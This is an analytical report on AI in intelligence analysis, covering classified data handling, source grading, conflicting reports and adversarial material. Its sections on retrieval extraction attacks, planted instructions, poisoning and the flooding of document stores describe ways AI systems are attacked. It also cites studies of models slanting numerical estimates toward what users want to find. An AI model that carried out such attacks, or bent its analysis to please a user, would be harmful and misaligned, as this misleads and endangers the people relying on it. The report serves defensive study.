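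The decision about "reasonable potential" therefore matters a great deal, and the agency that wants to use the system makes it. ODNI told the intelligence community's chief AI officer to develop guidelines for the decision. A strict agency would produce output that few people can read, while a lenient one would share more but risk exposing a source. ODNI also wants AI to carry forward the handling requirements of its data "as appropriate and feasible" and to keep inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable", wording that leaves room for systems that do neither very well.

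AI may soon help to assign classification markings. In October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial of an Air Force system called ACME, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. An Air Force notice had cited high error rates and frequent over-classification under the present manual process. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce these errors but could also misclassify information faster. A mistake would spread further in an AI workflow, because every later system that reads the document relies on its marking to decide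 who can see it.

### Letting a model read secrets or learn them

An AI system can use a secret document through retrieval or training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the document stays in the store, and the software can check the analyst's permissions before each search. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the document's text better. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of text. A document used in training influences the same weights as thousands of others, so no permission check can hide its influence from one user while leaving it for another.

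The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* presents retrieval as the industry's answer to the problem, partly on the word of Brian Raymond, whose company sells software for it. The engineering argument is still sound as far as it goes. If the clerk's file is closed to an analyst and the software removes it before the search, the model never receives it and cannot repeat it to her. The order matters because a system that searches everything, drafts an answer and then deletes the forbidden citations may leave the forbidden facts in the prose.

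Careful filtering can also make answers less accurate. Suppose an intercept in another compartment shows that the ministry cancelled the missile unit's move. The analyst's system cannot retrieve the intercept, so it finds three reports of the move and none contradicting them. Even a message that one result is unavailable could reveal to her that a secret source exists on the subject. ODNI requires AI access to follow the "responsibility to provide" principle in its directive on sharing intelligence, but this requirement doesn't override exemptions from discovery, which let agencies keep their most sensitive material out of other people's searches. An AI answer can therefore faithfully summarise everything its reader is allowed to see and still be wrong because it omits information that a colleague with different access can see.

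Tests on unclassified data show that both methods can leak. In 2023 Nils Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned language models on court cases, health-care text and company emails, then tried to extract personal details from them. They also tested differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single sentence affects the model much. It reduced the leakage, but about 3% of the personal details still came out. That rate would be unacceptable for a list of agents, though it might be tolerable for a list of customers.

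In 2024 Zhenting Qi and colleagues attacked retrieval systems by instructing them to repeat the text they had fetched. They extracted text from all 25 customised chatbots they tried, using at most two queries each. With 100 queries they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book word for word. This attack can reach only documents the system will fetch for the attacker, so with a correct permission check an analyst would obtain nothing she could not already open. But permissions on a large store are often broader than anyone intended, and an AI makes it easy to find whatever they fail to protect. The models in both tests are now old, and neither team used classified text, so the percentages are weak evidence of what an agency's system would leak today.

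The Pentagon nevertheless plans to train commercial AI models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays MIT Technology Review. Until now, The Decoder reports, models on classified networks could read secret data but not learn from it. Under the plan, the Pentagon would combine copies of the models with classified data in accredited data centres. It would keep ownership of the data, and company employees with clearances would see it only in rare cases. The Pentagon intends to test the models first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite pictures.

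A model trained on intelligence reports might well interpret their abbreviations better and retrieve the right ones more often. But it would be hard to argue that it could not reveal what it had learned. If an intelligence agency trained one model on material from twelve compartments, ICD 505 would by default restrict all its output to people with access to all twelve. The agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but then none of them could link reports from the same clerk across compartments. Training also makes source mapping harder, because the model reproduces text from its training data without a citation. If the clerk turns out to be a fraud, the agency can delete his reports from a document store in an afternoon, but removing their influence from a model may require retraining it.

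The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows that agencies also change suppliers. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for use on its networks for data classified Secret and above. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). An agency can connect a new model to the old document store, but it cannot transfer what the old model has learned in the same way. It would also have to guard or destroy the old weights as carefully as the reports used to train them.

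### Labels for secrecy and labels for trust

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organisation MITRE, built a model of secrecy labels with two main rules. A user or program may not read material above its own level, and a program that has read secrets may not write to a less secret file. The second rule is there because a program can copy a secret by accident or because someone has tampered with the program. ICD 505's default is based on a similar assumption, that anything the AI has been exposed to could turn up in anything it writes.

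The Bell-LaPadula model protects secrets whether or not they are true. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed its rules to protect integrity instead of secrecy. In his strict version, a trusted program may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted program may not write to trusted files. This would be useless for intelligence, because analysts have to read propaganda and reports from possible liars. Biba also described a looser version in which a program may read anything, but its own trust level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read.

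The two models can be combined by giving each item a secrecy level, a list of access restrictions and a trust level. When a program combines several items, as when an AI summarizes an intercept, an agent's report and a web page, the result takes the highest secrecy level, all of the restrictions and the lowest trust level. The trust scale here runs from "trusted" down through "ungraded" to "doubtful", on the view that a known reason for doubt is worse than no assessment.

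| Item | Secrecy | Restriction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept: the unit moves in May | Top Secret | One compartment | Trusted |
| Agent's report: it will go by road | Secret | Originator control | Ungraded |
| Web page: it has new missiles | Unclassified | None | Doubtful |
| AI summary of all three | Top Secret | Both of the above | Doubtful |

The summary inherits the intercept's secrecy and the web page's unreliability. This is safe, but it may mislead readers. A rumour that anyone could find online now carries a Top Secret stamp, which is probably more conspicuous than the warning about reliability. In experiments that Mark Travers and colleagues published in 2014, people judged the same foreign-policy document as higher quality when they were told that it had been secret. If the agency prints only the secrecy label, as existing rules allow, readers may trust the rumour more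 just because it is in the summary.

Labelling each claim separately would be much better. The claim about the date would remain Top Secret and trusted, the one about the route Secret and ungraded, and the one about the missiles unclassified and doubtful. A reader without access to the intercept could then receive the claim about the route, if the originator agreed. But this works only if the model maps each claim to the correct source. If it attaches the web page's claim to the intercept, the rumour will be labelled as trusted. Some sentences also can't be separated. "The move will strengthen the coast because the unit has new missiles" depends on both the intercept and the web page, so it needs both sets of labels.

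A trust label also isn't a probability. If the web page is independent of the intercept and also predicts a move in May, it makes the move slightly more likely, even though the rule for combining labels lowers the pair to "doubtful". The label shows that weak material went into the answer, but someone still has to judge how much that matters. That person needs the authority to raise a label after checking, just as an official needs authority to declassify a document. ICD 505 has a detailed rule for passing secrecy from input to output but no equivalent rule for trust.

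### The source map as a target

A complete source map would link every judgment to its reports, every report to a source, and every source to a real person. An adversary who stole it would learn the sources' names, what the agency believed about him, which of his telephones it was listening to, and which of his lies it had accepted. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with access to the agency's Soviet cases, began selling the identities of its agents to Moscow, and at least ten of them were executed. Ames needed his job to reach those cases, but a searchable map could give the same knowledge to anyone who broke into one system.

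Spies and hackers do get into the agencies' computers. In November 2026 hackers breached an unclassified system that the CIA, ODNI and NGA use, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026), which relays other outlets' reporting. Analysts use the system for open-source work, and officials believe the hackers used an AI hacking tool. A person familiar with the matter told DiMolfetta (*CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, 2026) that the disruption did not affect classified systems. None of these accounts mentions stolen source records. Classified networks are much harder to reach because they are generally not connected to the internet, though that would not have stopped an insider like Ames. Still, even an open-source system may keep records of what analysts ask, and a country would learn a good deal from a year of questions about one stretch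 of its coast.

Leaving names out of the map gives sources only limited protection. Suppose the clerk's ministry has 2,000 employees and each of his reports contains a detail that only one in ten of them could have known, such as what someone said at a particular meeting. After one report, the ministry's security officers have about 200 suspects. If the details are unrelated, they have about 20 after two reports and about two after three, and after four the clerk is probably the only suspect left. In practice the search would take longer, because people who attend one meeting tend to attend the next, so each new detail rules out fewer suspects. The officers can narrow the list this way only if they know that the reports come from one person. They could learn that from a source map with a stable identifier for each source, even if the identifier were a random number, but analysts need the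 same identifier to detect circular reporting.

Each of those four reports might be harmless by itself. Wallin raised a similar worry about the Pentagon's trial, that an adversary could work out a secret by combining pieces that officials had declassified separately. This is called classification by compilation, which means that a collection can be more secret than any item in it. ICD 505 lists it among the things that officials must consider when they classify AI output. Retrieval makes the problem harder to control. If an analyst has permission to open every one of the clerk's reports, a permission check that looks at one document at a time will approve them all. If she then asks for a summary of everything this source has reported, the AI will put on one page what the security officers would otherwise have to piece together themselves.

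An agency can reduce the danger by splitting the map, so that a thief would need both halves. Analysts could use a different identifier for a source in each compartment, while a few officers on the collecting side kept the list that links those identifiers to each other and to names. But the analysts, and any AI they use, would then depend on those officers to learn whether two sources are the same person and whether anyone has checked him. In the Curveball case, the officers who could have answered worked for the German service. The most candid warning on record came from a German official over lunch, and he said his service would deny it.

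## Can people or machines grade sources when reports conflict?

When an agency won't tell an analyst who a source is, it can still send her a grade. NATO and many national services use a two-character code, with a letter for the source and a number for the report. In experiments, trained officers interpreted the same grade very differently and struggled to treat the letter and the number as separate judgments. Grades matter most when reports conflict, and in those cases language models are no more dependable than people, though their weaknesses are different.

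### A letter for the source and a number for the report

The code comes from the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division in the Second World War, and people call it the Admiralty system or the NATO system. The letter describes the source's record. In the 2003 NATO definitions, which Dragos posted on a working group's online forum, an A is a "tried and trusted source" and a B has been right before but still leaves some doubt. An F means that nobody can judge the source, usually because it is new. The number describes the report's content, from 1 for information that other sources confirm to 5 for improbable information. A 6 means that nobody can judge the information. The clerk in the foreign defence ministry might be a B, and his report that the missile unit will move in May might be a 2.

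Officers are supposed to rate the source's reliability (the letter) independently of the report's credibility (the number), because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can tell the truth.

Two of the definitions work badly when reports conflict. A report gets a 1 if another source confirms it, so if the clerk is talking to two services, he can confirm his own prediction. A report gets a 5 if it contradicts earlier information or departs sharply from the target's established pattern. That rule usually makes sense, but it would give a bad grade to the first true report of a surprise attack, because a country about to launch one is also departing from its pattern.

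### How officers use the grades

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a 1968 study by Baker and colleagues of the grades on reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of those that did, 87% had a letter and number in matching positions on their scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2. If two reports conflict and both are B2, the grades can't help the analyst choose. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence judgment for the Canadian defence department, suggested in 2019 that B2 is popular because it is a safe way to rate a report favourably without sounding overconfident.

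Some matching is reasonable, because when an officer knows only who sent a report, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. But the match was so common that officers were probably basing one grade on the other. A 1978 study by Murray Miron and colleagues suggested that they derive the number from the letter.

In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer about 15% of the time on the letter and about half the time on the number. A flow chart of simple questions didn't improve their grading.

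Samet studied the people who read the grades. His subjects were 37 Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the scales before. He asked them, among other things, how likely a reported attack was if they knew only the letter or only the number. These were their average answers:

| Source reliability | Chance that the report is true | Information credibility | Chance that the report is true |
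|---|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | 86% | 1, confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B, usually reliable | 73% | 2, probably true | 79% |
| C, fairly reliable | 57% | 3, possibly true | 61% |
| D, not usually reliable | 36% | 4, doubtfully true | 38% |
| E, unreliable | 18% | 5, improbable | 21% |
| F, cannot be judged | Not asked | 6, cannot be judged | Not asked |

The individual answers were far apart, although the averages look orderly. One captain took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that the report was true, and another took it to mean 80%. In odds, the second captain's estimate was six times the first's. Of the 49 officers who attended both sessions, Samet had already excluded 12 for giving incoherent answers, so the real spread may be wider.

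Only 10 of the 37 captains treated the two scales as independent, as the Army's manual required. The others expected an A source to produce a 1, a B source to produce a 2, and so on. When the captains saw both grades, the number influenced their judgments much more than the letter did. Samet gave them 100 pairs of conflicting reports, such as an A3 saying that the enemy would attack one camp and a C1 saying it would attack another. They chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Lowering the letter by two grades reduced their estimates about as much as lowering the number by one.

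These studies suggest that officers may partly base the credibility number, which readers trust most, on the reliability letter. An analyst who sees B2 thinks she has two favourable judgments, one of the source and one of the report, but the officer who assigned the rating may have made only one.

The captains did agree on the order of the grades. When Samet compared their rankings of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the average correlation between pairs of captains was 0.89. So a triage program could reasonably use the grades to sort reports. But if it converted a C into 57% and calculated from that number, it would assume more precision than the grade has.

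Samet recommended replacing both scales with a single estimate of how likely the report is to be true, while keeping a separate record of each source for the people who manage collection. A single number would be clearer to read but harder to correct later. If the clerk turned out to be a fraud, nobody could tell how much of the number had depended on trusting him.

*The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) complicates the claim that the number dominates. In the study, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public judged combinations of grades. The two scales counted about equally for most questions. But the analysts rated an E1 report as more likely to be accurate than an A5, and the A5 as more trustworthy than the E1. An agency could therefore rank the same two reports differently depending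 on whether it asks about accuracy or trustworthiness. The public's answers were broadly similar, so experience as an analyst seems to make little difference, although only 62% of the analysts were familiar with the scales.

Researchers still disagree about whether a clash between letter and number also makes a person less consistent. In 2023 Mandel, Irwin and colleagues asked analysts to rate the same grades twice and found that their answers changed more when the letter and number clashed. Kelly and colleagues rescored those data with a different formula, and the pattern disappeared. In their own experiments, participants were most consistent when the letter and number clashed moderately. Their participants saw only the codes, so it is hard to say what an analyst would do with a real report.

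### How language models weigh conflicting documents

A language model could in principle apply one standard to every report, which the captains could not, but the value of that depends on the standard. In 2024 Alexander Wan and colleagues gave models disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, along with real web pages that disagreed. The models mostly followed the pages most relevant to the question and largely ignored features that people use to judge quality, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A model using that standard would rank a rumour that answers the analyst's question directly above a careful report that answers it indirectly.

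Those models are old, and newer ones are somewhat sensitive to sources. Jakob Schuster and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with public weights and found that they favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media. But repeating the claim from the weaker source reversed this preference. This is a serious flaw in a tool for intelligence work, where a single source's claim often reaches the analyst through several channels.

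A 2025 test by Han Wang and colleagues combined ambiguous questions with wrong or irrelevant documents. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, gave an exactly correct set of answers only about a third of the time. Having several copies of a model each read one document and then debate the answer helped, but the copies still did poorly when one answer had many more supporting documents than another.

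A document can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2024) altered facts such as drug doses in documents and gave them to models that otherwise gave the right answer. More than 60% of the time, the models replaced their correct answer with the wrong one in the document. They were less likely to do so when the altered figure was far from the true one. Jian Xie and colleagues (2023) found that models readily accepted a coherent document that contradicted their training if it was the only evidence. If another document agreed with the training, they tended to follow that one.

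Resisting a strange claim is usually right when the claim is about a drug dose, but it is riskier in intelligence, where agencies pay for secrets because the public record is incomplete or wrong. A model's training data contains years of articles about what a foreign army normally does. If one report says the army is about to do something else and another says it isn't, the model starts out biased toward the second. None of these experiments used classified reports or Admiralty grades, so they show which errors to look for but not how often an agency's system would make them.

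### When the analyst wants a particular answer

The wording of a request can also change the conclusion. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models invented hospital prices from before and after a merger. They knew the right answer because they had built in a price rise, which was confined to three of six departments and averaged 4.17% by the end of the period. They paired the same data with three prompts. One asked the model to determine the merger's effect, one said the user wanted to show that hospitals had raised prices, and one said the user wanted to show that they had not. They collected 2,160 responses, including those to a second version that relabelled the hospitals as shops.

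The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often changed their estimates the most when the user wanted to find no rise. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply. Allen and Peterson measured each cut as a share of the neutral estimate, so a drop from 4% to 1% would score 75%. They think the trade-off may come from greater ability, because a stronger model can find more defensible ways to analyse the data and is also better at inferring what the user hopes to hear.

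This result has several limitations. The 14 models came from only four companies, so they are not 14 independent cases. The scoring gives extra credit to a model that raises its estimate when the user wants a lower one, although a stable model wouldn't change its estimate at all. The phrase "I want to show" could also be read as a request to argue one side. Allen and Peterson reply that a model can present the findings sympathetically without changing the numbers, which seems right for an analytic tool. The bigger limitation is that the task was statistical and didn't involve choosing between two agents who contradicted each other.

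Even so, the way an intelligence question is asked probably affects the answer. An analyst who has already told her boss that the missile unit will move may ask the system to "pull together the reporting on the May move", which assumes the move will happen. Allen and Peterson suggest asking the same question three ways, once neutrally, once as if hoping for a yes and once as if hoping for a no. If the answers differ, something other than the evidence is affecting them. An agency could run this check on secret material without knowing the true answer, which makes it easier to run than almost any other test.

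### How a summary erases the report that disagrees

Suppose an AI system retrieves eight reports on the missile unit. Seven say it will move in May, and the eighth says the ministry has cancelled the move. The model writes, "Reporting indicates that the unit will move in May," and cites the seven. A reviewer who checks the citations will find that they all support the sentence, but will not see the eighth report because the model left it out.

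The loss can become permanent if another system builds on the summary. That system receives one unhedged sentence with no sign of the dispute. A later report that the move is off would then look like an outlier, when it would be the second such report.

Models do omit differences between sources. In 2024 Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues assembled 245 news stories, with ten articles on each, and asked models to summarise the points on which the articles differed. GPT-4 covered less than 40% of the differing information on average. Today's models may do better, but most requests for a summary don't ask for disagreements.

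Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, argues that an AI agent that selects and ranks reports may limit what an analyst considers before the analyst starts to think. Her article is a commentary and doesn't measure this effect, but the mechanism is simple. As a simple partial remedy, the system could mark every retrieved report as supporting, contradicting or not addressing the main claim, and print the contradicting ones in their original words above the summary. This wouldn't recover reports that the search missed, and a model could still mark a report wrongly.

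### The warnings before the 1973 war

People erased minority reports long before they had software to do it. On October 6, 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israel had plenty of warning. King Hussein of Jordan had told the Israeli prime minister in late September that Syrian troops were in position to attack. Egypt had massed its army along the Suez Canal, and in the two days before the attack, Soviet families hurriedly left both countries.

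Israeli military intelligence explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. Its analysts relied on what Israelis call the "conceptzia", which Graves describes as the assumption that Egypt would not attack until it had air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. In the first days of October, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior did not forward them. On the eve of the war, military intelligence still rated the chance of an Egyptian attack as low.

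Agreement among analysts did not help. American agencies also thought war unlikely, but partly because they trusted Israel's judgment of its neighbours. An AI system that read all of that week's finished assessments and adopted the majority view would have predicted peace.

The best-placed source was Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser and an aide to his successor, Sadat. Marwan had been giving Egyptian secrets to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, since about 1970. His material had helped persuade the Israelis that Egypt would wait for long-range bombers and missiles before attacking. In spring 1973 he warned of a war in May that did not happen. On the night of October 5 he met the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, in London and told him that Egypt would attack the next day at about sunset, but the attack came at about two in the afternoon.

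Marwan's record supported conflicting grades. His documents were excellent, which suggests an A, but his last war warning had been false, which suggests something lower. The new warning contradicted the official assessment and the pattern of the previous years, so its content might have earned a 5 under NATO's later definitions.

Eli Zeira, who ran military intelligence in 1973 and lost his job over the failure, later argued that Marwan was a double agent who had built up Israel's false belief that Egypt would wait, then warned Israel too late and gave the wrong hour. Zamir insisted that Marwan was genuine. The warning led Israel to start calling up its reserves that morning, which Egypt would hardly have wanted. Marwan may not have known the right hour, because Egypt and Syria had settled it only a few days earlier. Both men had an interest in the answer. Zeira was less to blame for being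 fooled if Marwan was a double agent, while a genuine Marwan would mean that Zamir had run one of the best agents in Israel's history. Marwan fell to his death from a London balcony in 2007, and historians still disagree about which side he worked for.

Past reliability can't settle this dispute, because a double agent also has to be reliable most of the time for Israel to trust him. Suppose 95% of a genuine agent's documents are true, compared with 90% of a double agent's. Each true document then multiplies the odds that the agent is genuine by only about 1.06. Twenty true documents in a row, if each is a separate test, would only triple the odds. That record would easily earn him an A for reliability, but the grade would be of very little help in deciding whether to believe him on the night before a war.

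### Does analysis of competing hypotheses help?

Intelligence agencies have a method for weighing conflicting reports, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed it to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and the evidence, then marks whether each item of evidence fits each hypothesis. She looks mainly for evidence against each hypothesis and favours the one with the least against it. Finally, she checks how much the result depends on a few items and says what future events would change it.

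Here is a short version for October 5, 1973:

| Evidence | An exercise | A real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt masses troops at the canal | Fits | Fits |
| Egypt lacks long-range bombers | Fits | Doesn't fit, if Egypt is waiting for them |
| Soviet families leave in a hurry | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Marwan says war will start tomorrow | Doesn't fit, if he is genuine | Fits |

The table shows that the troops, the most visible evidence, don't help to choose between the hypotheses. It also makes the two crucial assumptions explicit, so a reviewer can challenge them. But it can't establish whether Egypt was really waiting for bombers or whether Marwan was genuine, so an analyst who believed in the conceptzia could have filled it in honestly and still predicted an exercise.

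Experiments provide little evidence that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) makes judgments more accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts newly trained in ACH with others from the same cohort who had no ACH training and could use any method. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate, and less coherent, meaning they more often failed to add up properly.

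Dhami et al. (2019) found that analysts trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports an existing belief, was mixed, and ACH may have increased inconsistency and error. The two papers share authors, so they aren't fully independent. Working separately, Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias.

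Some evidence does favor ACH. In a 2008 study by Paul Lehner and colleagues, people investigated an explosion aboard a US battleship, and ACH reduced confirmation bias, though only among those with no experience as analysts. Defenders can also fairly say that the experiments tested short tasks with tidy numerical answers. ACH may be more useful for making analysts consider a hypothesis they would otherwise have ignored, or as a record for reviewers, and those uses have been tested much less. For now, an agency could reasonably require the ACH table as documentation, but it shouldn't treat a completed table as a reason for higher confidence.

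A language model could fill in an ACH table in seconds, which would at least keep tired analysts from skipping steps. The cells would still contain assumptions, and a model that is biased toward what its user hopes is true could mark the evidence to match. The three-way test of prompts would be useful here too, since a person needs to check any cell that changes with the wording.

Mandel and colleagues had much more success with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Averaging works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel. It would work less well if all the analysts had read the same misleading summary. Averaging twenty answers from one language model would also help less than averaging answers from twenty people, because the model's answers all come from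 the same training and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

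## What can an adversary do to material that an AI system will read?

Averaging judgments works when people's mistakes are accidental and differ from one another, but an adversary who supplies the reports can deliberately make them all wrong in the same direction. Intelligence services did this to each other long before AI, and the best-documented case is Britain's deception of Germany in the Second World War.

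### How Britain ran Germany's spies

MI5, Britain's security service, caught most of the agents Germany sent to Britain and persuaded many to work for the British. Other agents volunteered. The Twenty Committee decided what these agents could tell Germany. John Masterman, its chairman, later wrote that the British had in effect run Germany's espionage system in Britain.

Much of what the agents sent was true, because Germany could check some of it and would have dropped a source who was always wrong. The best of them was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard with the code name Garbo. In November 1942 he sent his German handlers a letter with accurate signs that the Allies were about to land in North Africa. The British made sure it was postmarked before the landings but arrived after them. The Germans regretted the delay and praised his work. Garbo also claimed to have more than two dozen sub-agents, all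 of whom he and MI5 had invented.

In 1944 the Allies used this credit for Operation Fortitude, which aimed to hide their plan to land in Normandy. One part suggested that the main attack would come near Calais, from a largely fictional army group in south-east England. Garbo's imaginary network reported troops there. Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer code-named Brutus, described the same army group from a post he pretended to hold at its headquarters. Radio operators imitated the traffic of a real army group, and dummy landing craft lay in the rivers. The agents' reports, the radio traffic and the dummy craft all matched because the same planners had coordinated them.

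In the early hours of June 6, Garbo tried to warn Germany of the invasion, too late to do any harm. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion. His message reached Hitler's headquarters, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much credit the agents deserve, since Calais was the shortest crossing and German commanders already expected an attack there.

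Source mapping would not have protected the Germans, because Garbo and Brutus were two real people with separate careers, and an accurate map would have shown two original sources. The British also knew which lies were working, because their codebreakers were reading much of the German secret service's radio traffic.

### How much a possibly controlled source can prove

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an adversary controls the clerk in the foreign defence ministry. If so, he will report that the missile unit is moving in May whether or not that is true. Suppose also that an uncontrolled clerk always reports a real move and never reports a false one.

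The clerk is certain to report the move if it is real, but if it isn't, he reports it only if he is controlled, and the chance of that is 20%. His report is therefore five times as likely if the move is real, so it multiplies the odds of a real move by five. An analyst who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 5 to 4, or 56%. More generally, if the chance of control is *p*, the report can multiply the odds by at most 1/*p*, however well placed the clerk is.

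| Chance that each source is controlled | Most that one report can multiply the odds | A 20% prior after one source | A 20% prior after two sources, if control of each is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 10 | 71% | 96% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 86% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 50% |

The last column applies only if control of one source is independent of control of the other. Control of Germany's agents in Britain was far from independent. If one adversary controls either all the sources or none, a report from a second or even a tenth source adds nothing, and the 86% in the third row falls back to 56%.

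The limit is a little too strict for routine claims. A double agent mostly passes on the truth, so even a controlled clerk might not lie about this move. If he would invent it only half the time, his report could multiply the odds by ten. But an adversary who has spent years building up a source will probably use that trust for the claim that matters most, as Britain did in June 1944, so the strict limit is safer for an important warning.

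An AI system that reads the clerk's reports faces the same limit, and greater skill with language will not raise it. The system also gives an adversary more ways to interfere. An adversary can write false content that reads well, flood the document store to change its ranking, hide instructions in documents that the agency collects, or poison the training data or the document store. Fortitude depended on false content and volume. Hidden instructions and poisoned training data work only on machines. The published tests all used unclassified material.

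### False content that reads well

A language model can write a false report in the format of a real one within seconds, so clumsy wording no longer reveals a forgery. Janku, Xiao and Caris tested whether a language model could catch such fakes in published reports on hackers and their methods (*An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, 2025). Their tool picks out a report's main claims, searches the web for corroboration and looks up technical details, such as internet addresses, in public databases. It then estimates how likely the report is to be misleading.

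They ran the tool on 50 genuine reports, 50 that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro had invented, and 50 genuine ones in which they had changed important details by hand. It correctly identified 96% of the invented reports but only 78% of the altered ones. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both misses and false alarms, were 0.95 and 0.79. The invented reports it missed tended to mention real incidents and avoid checkable claims.

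An adversary would do better to change one detail in a true report than to invent a whole report, which is roughly how MI5 worked. Kevin Wu and colleagues' experiment with altered drug doses supports this, since models accepted a wrong dose more readily when it was close to the right one.

The tool would also have trouble with secret reports, because it relies on finding the same claim elsewhere. It wrongly flagged some genuine reports of new threats that few other sources had covered yet. An agency recruits a clerk to learn things that nobody has published, so his best reports would look the most suspicious. But a false story that an adversary had already spread across the web would look well supported.

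A model's resistance to falsehood can also depend on language. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) audited four open models that share a base model but have been adapted for different language communities. It tested them in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten contested subjects from the war in Ukraine, including Crimea and the atrocities at Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, the model for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian disinformation and the model for Russian users was the most resistant. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but an agency that tests its system in English can't assume that the results will hold for Russian intercepts.

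### Flooding and the dispute over Pravda

Retrieval systems usually pass a limited number of passages to the model. Suppose the limit is ten, and an adversary has planted fifty rewordings of the claim that the unit will move in May. These rewordings could fill all ten places and push out the one report that the ministry has cancelled the move, even if none of them is convincing by itself. Repetition can also affect how the model weighs the passages it receives. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a weak source made models prefer it.

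The Pravda network is the largest suspected attempt to plant text for AI systems to read. Its roughly 150 websites republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The network produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the articles might be meant for machines, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes this only as a "potential intent".

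NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reached a much more confident conclusion. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim as an innocent user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to generate misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites.

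*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result a few weeks later. The researchers put 13 questions, asked from Britain and Switzerland, to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, and repeated each one to allow for chance. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link as support. Almost all the citations appeared in answers to questions about obscure details that the mainstream press had not covered. The researchers attributed the citations to "data voids", subjects with little reliable material available.

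Part of the gap comes from how the two groups designed their tests. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to elicit misinformation, and NewsGuard counted an answer that repeated the claim as misinformation even if it attached a caution to the claim. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also complained that NewsGuard had not released its full set of prompts. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, so nobody can compare the four that both groups tested. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that even the innocent prompts had produced false answers. The study by Alyukov and colleagues was small, with 416 answers to only 13 questions, and they call it preliminary.

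The academics are probably right that an ordinary user will rarely encounter Pravda's claims. But their explanation offers little reassurance to an intelligence agency, because its analysts often ask obscure questions. Hardly anyone publishes articles about roadworks near one missile base, so a few planted pages could make up most of what a search finds. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could deliberately target a data void, though they doubt that Pravda does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not others have covered the subject. An article in Lawfare describes how a false story can fill a void after spreading through enough fringe outlets, even if nobody aimed it at a chatbot.

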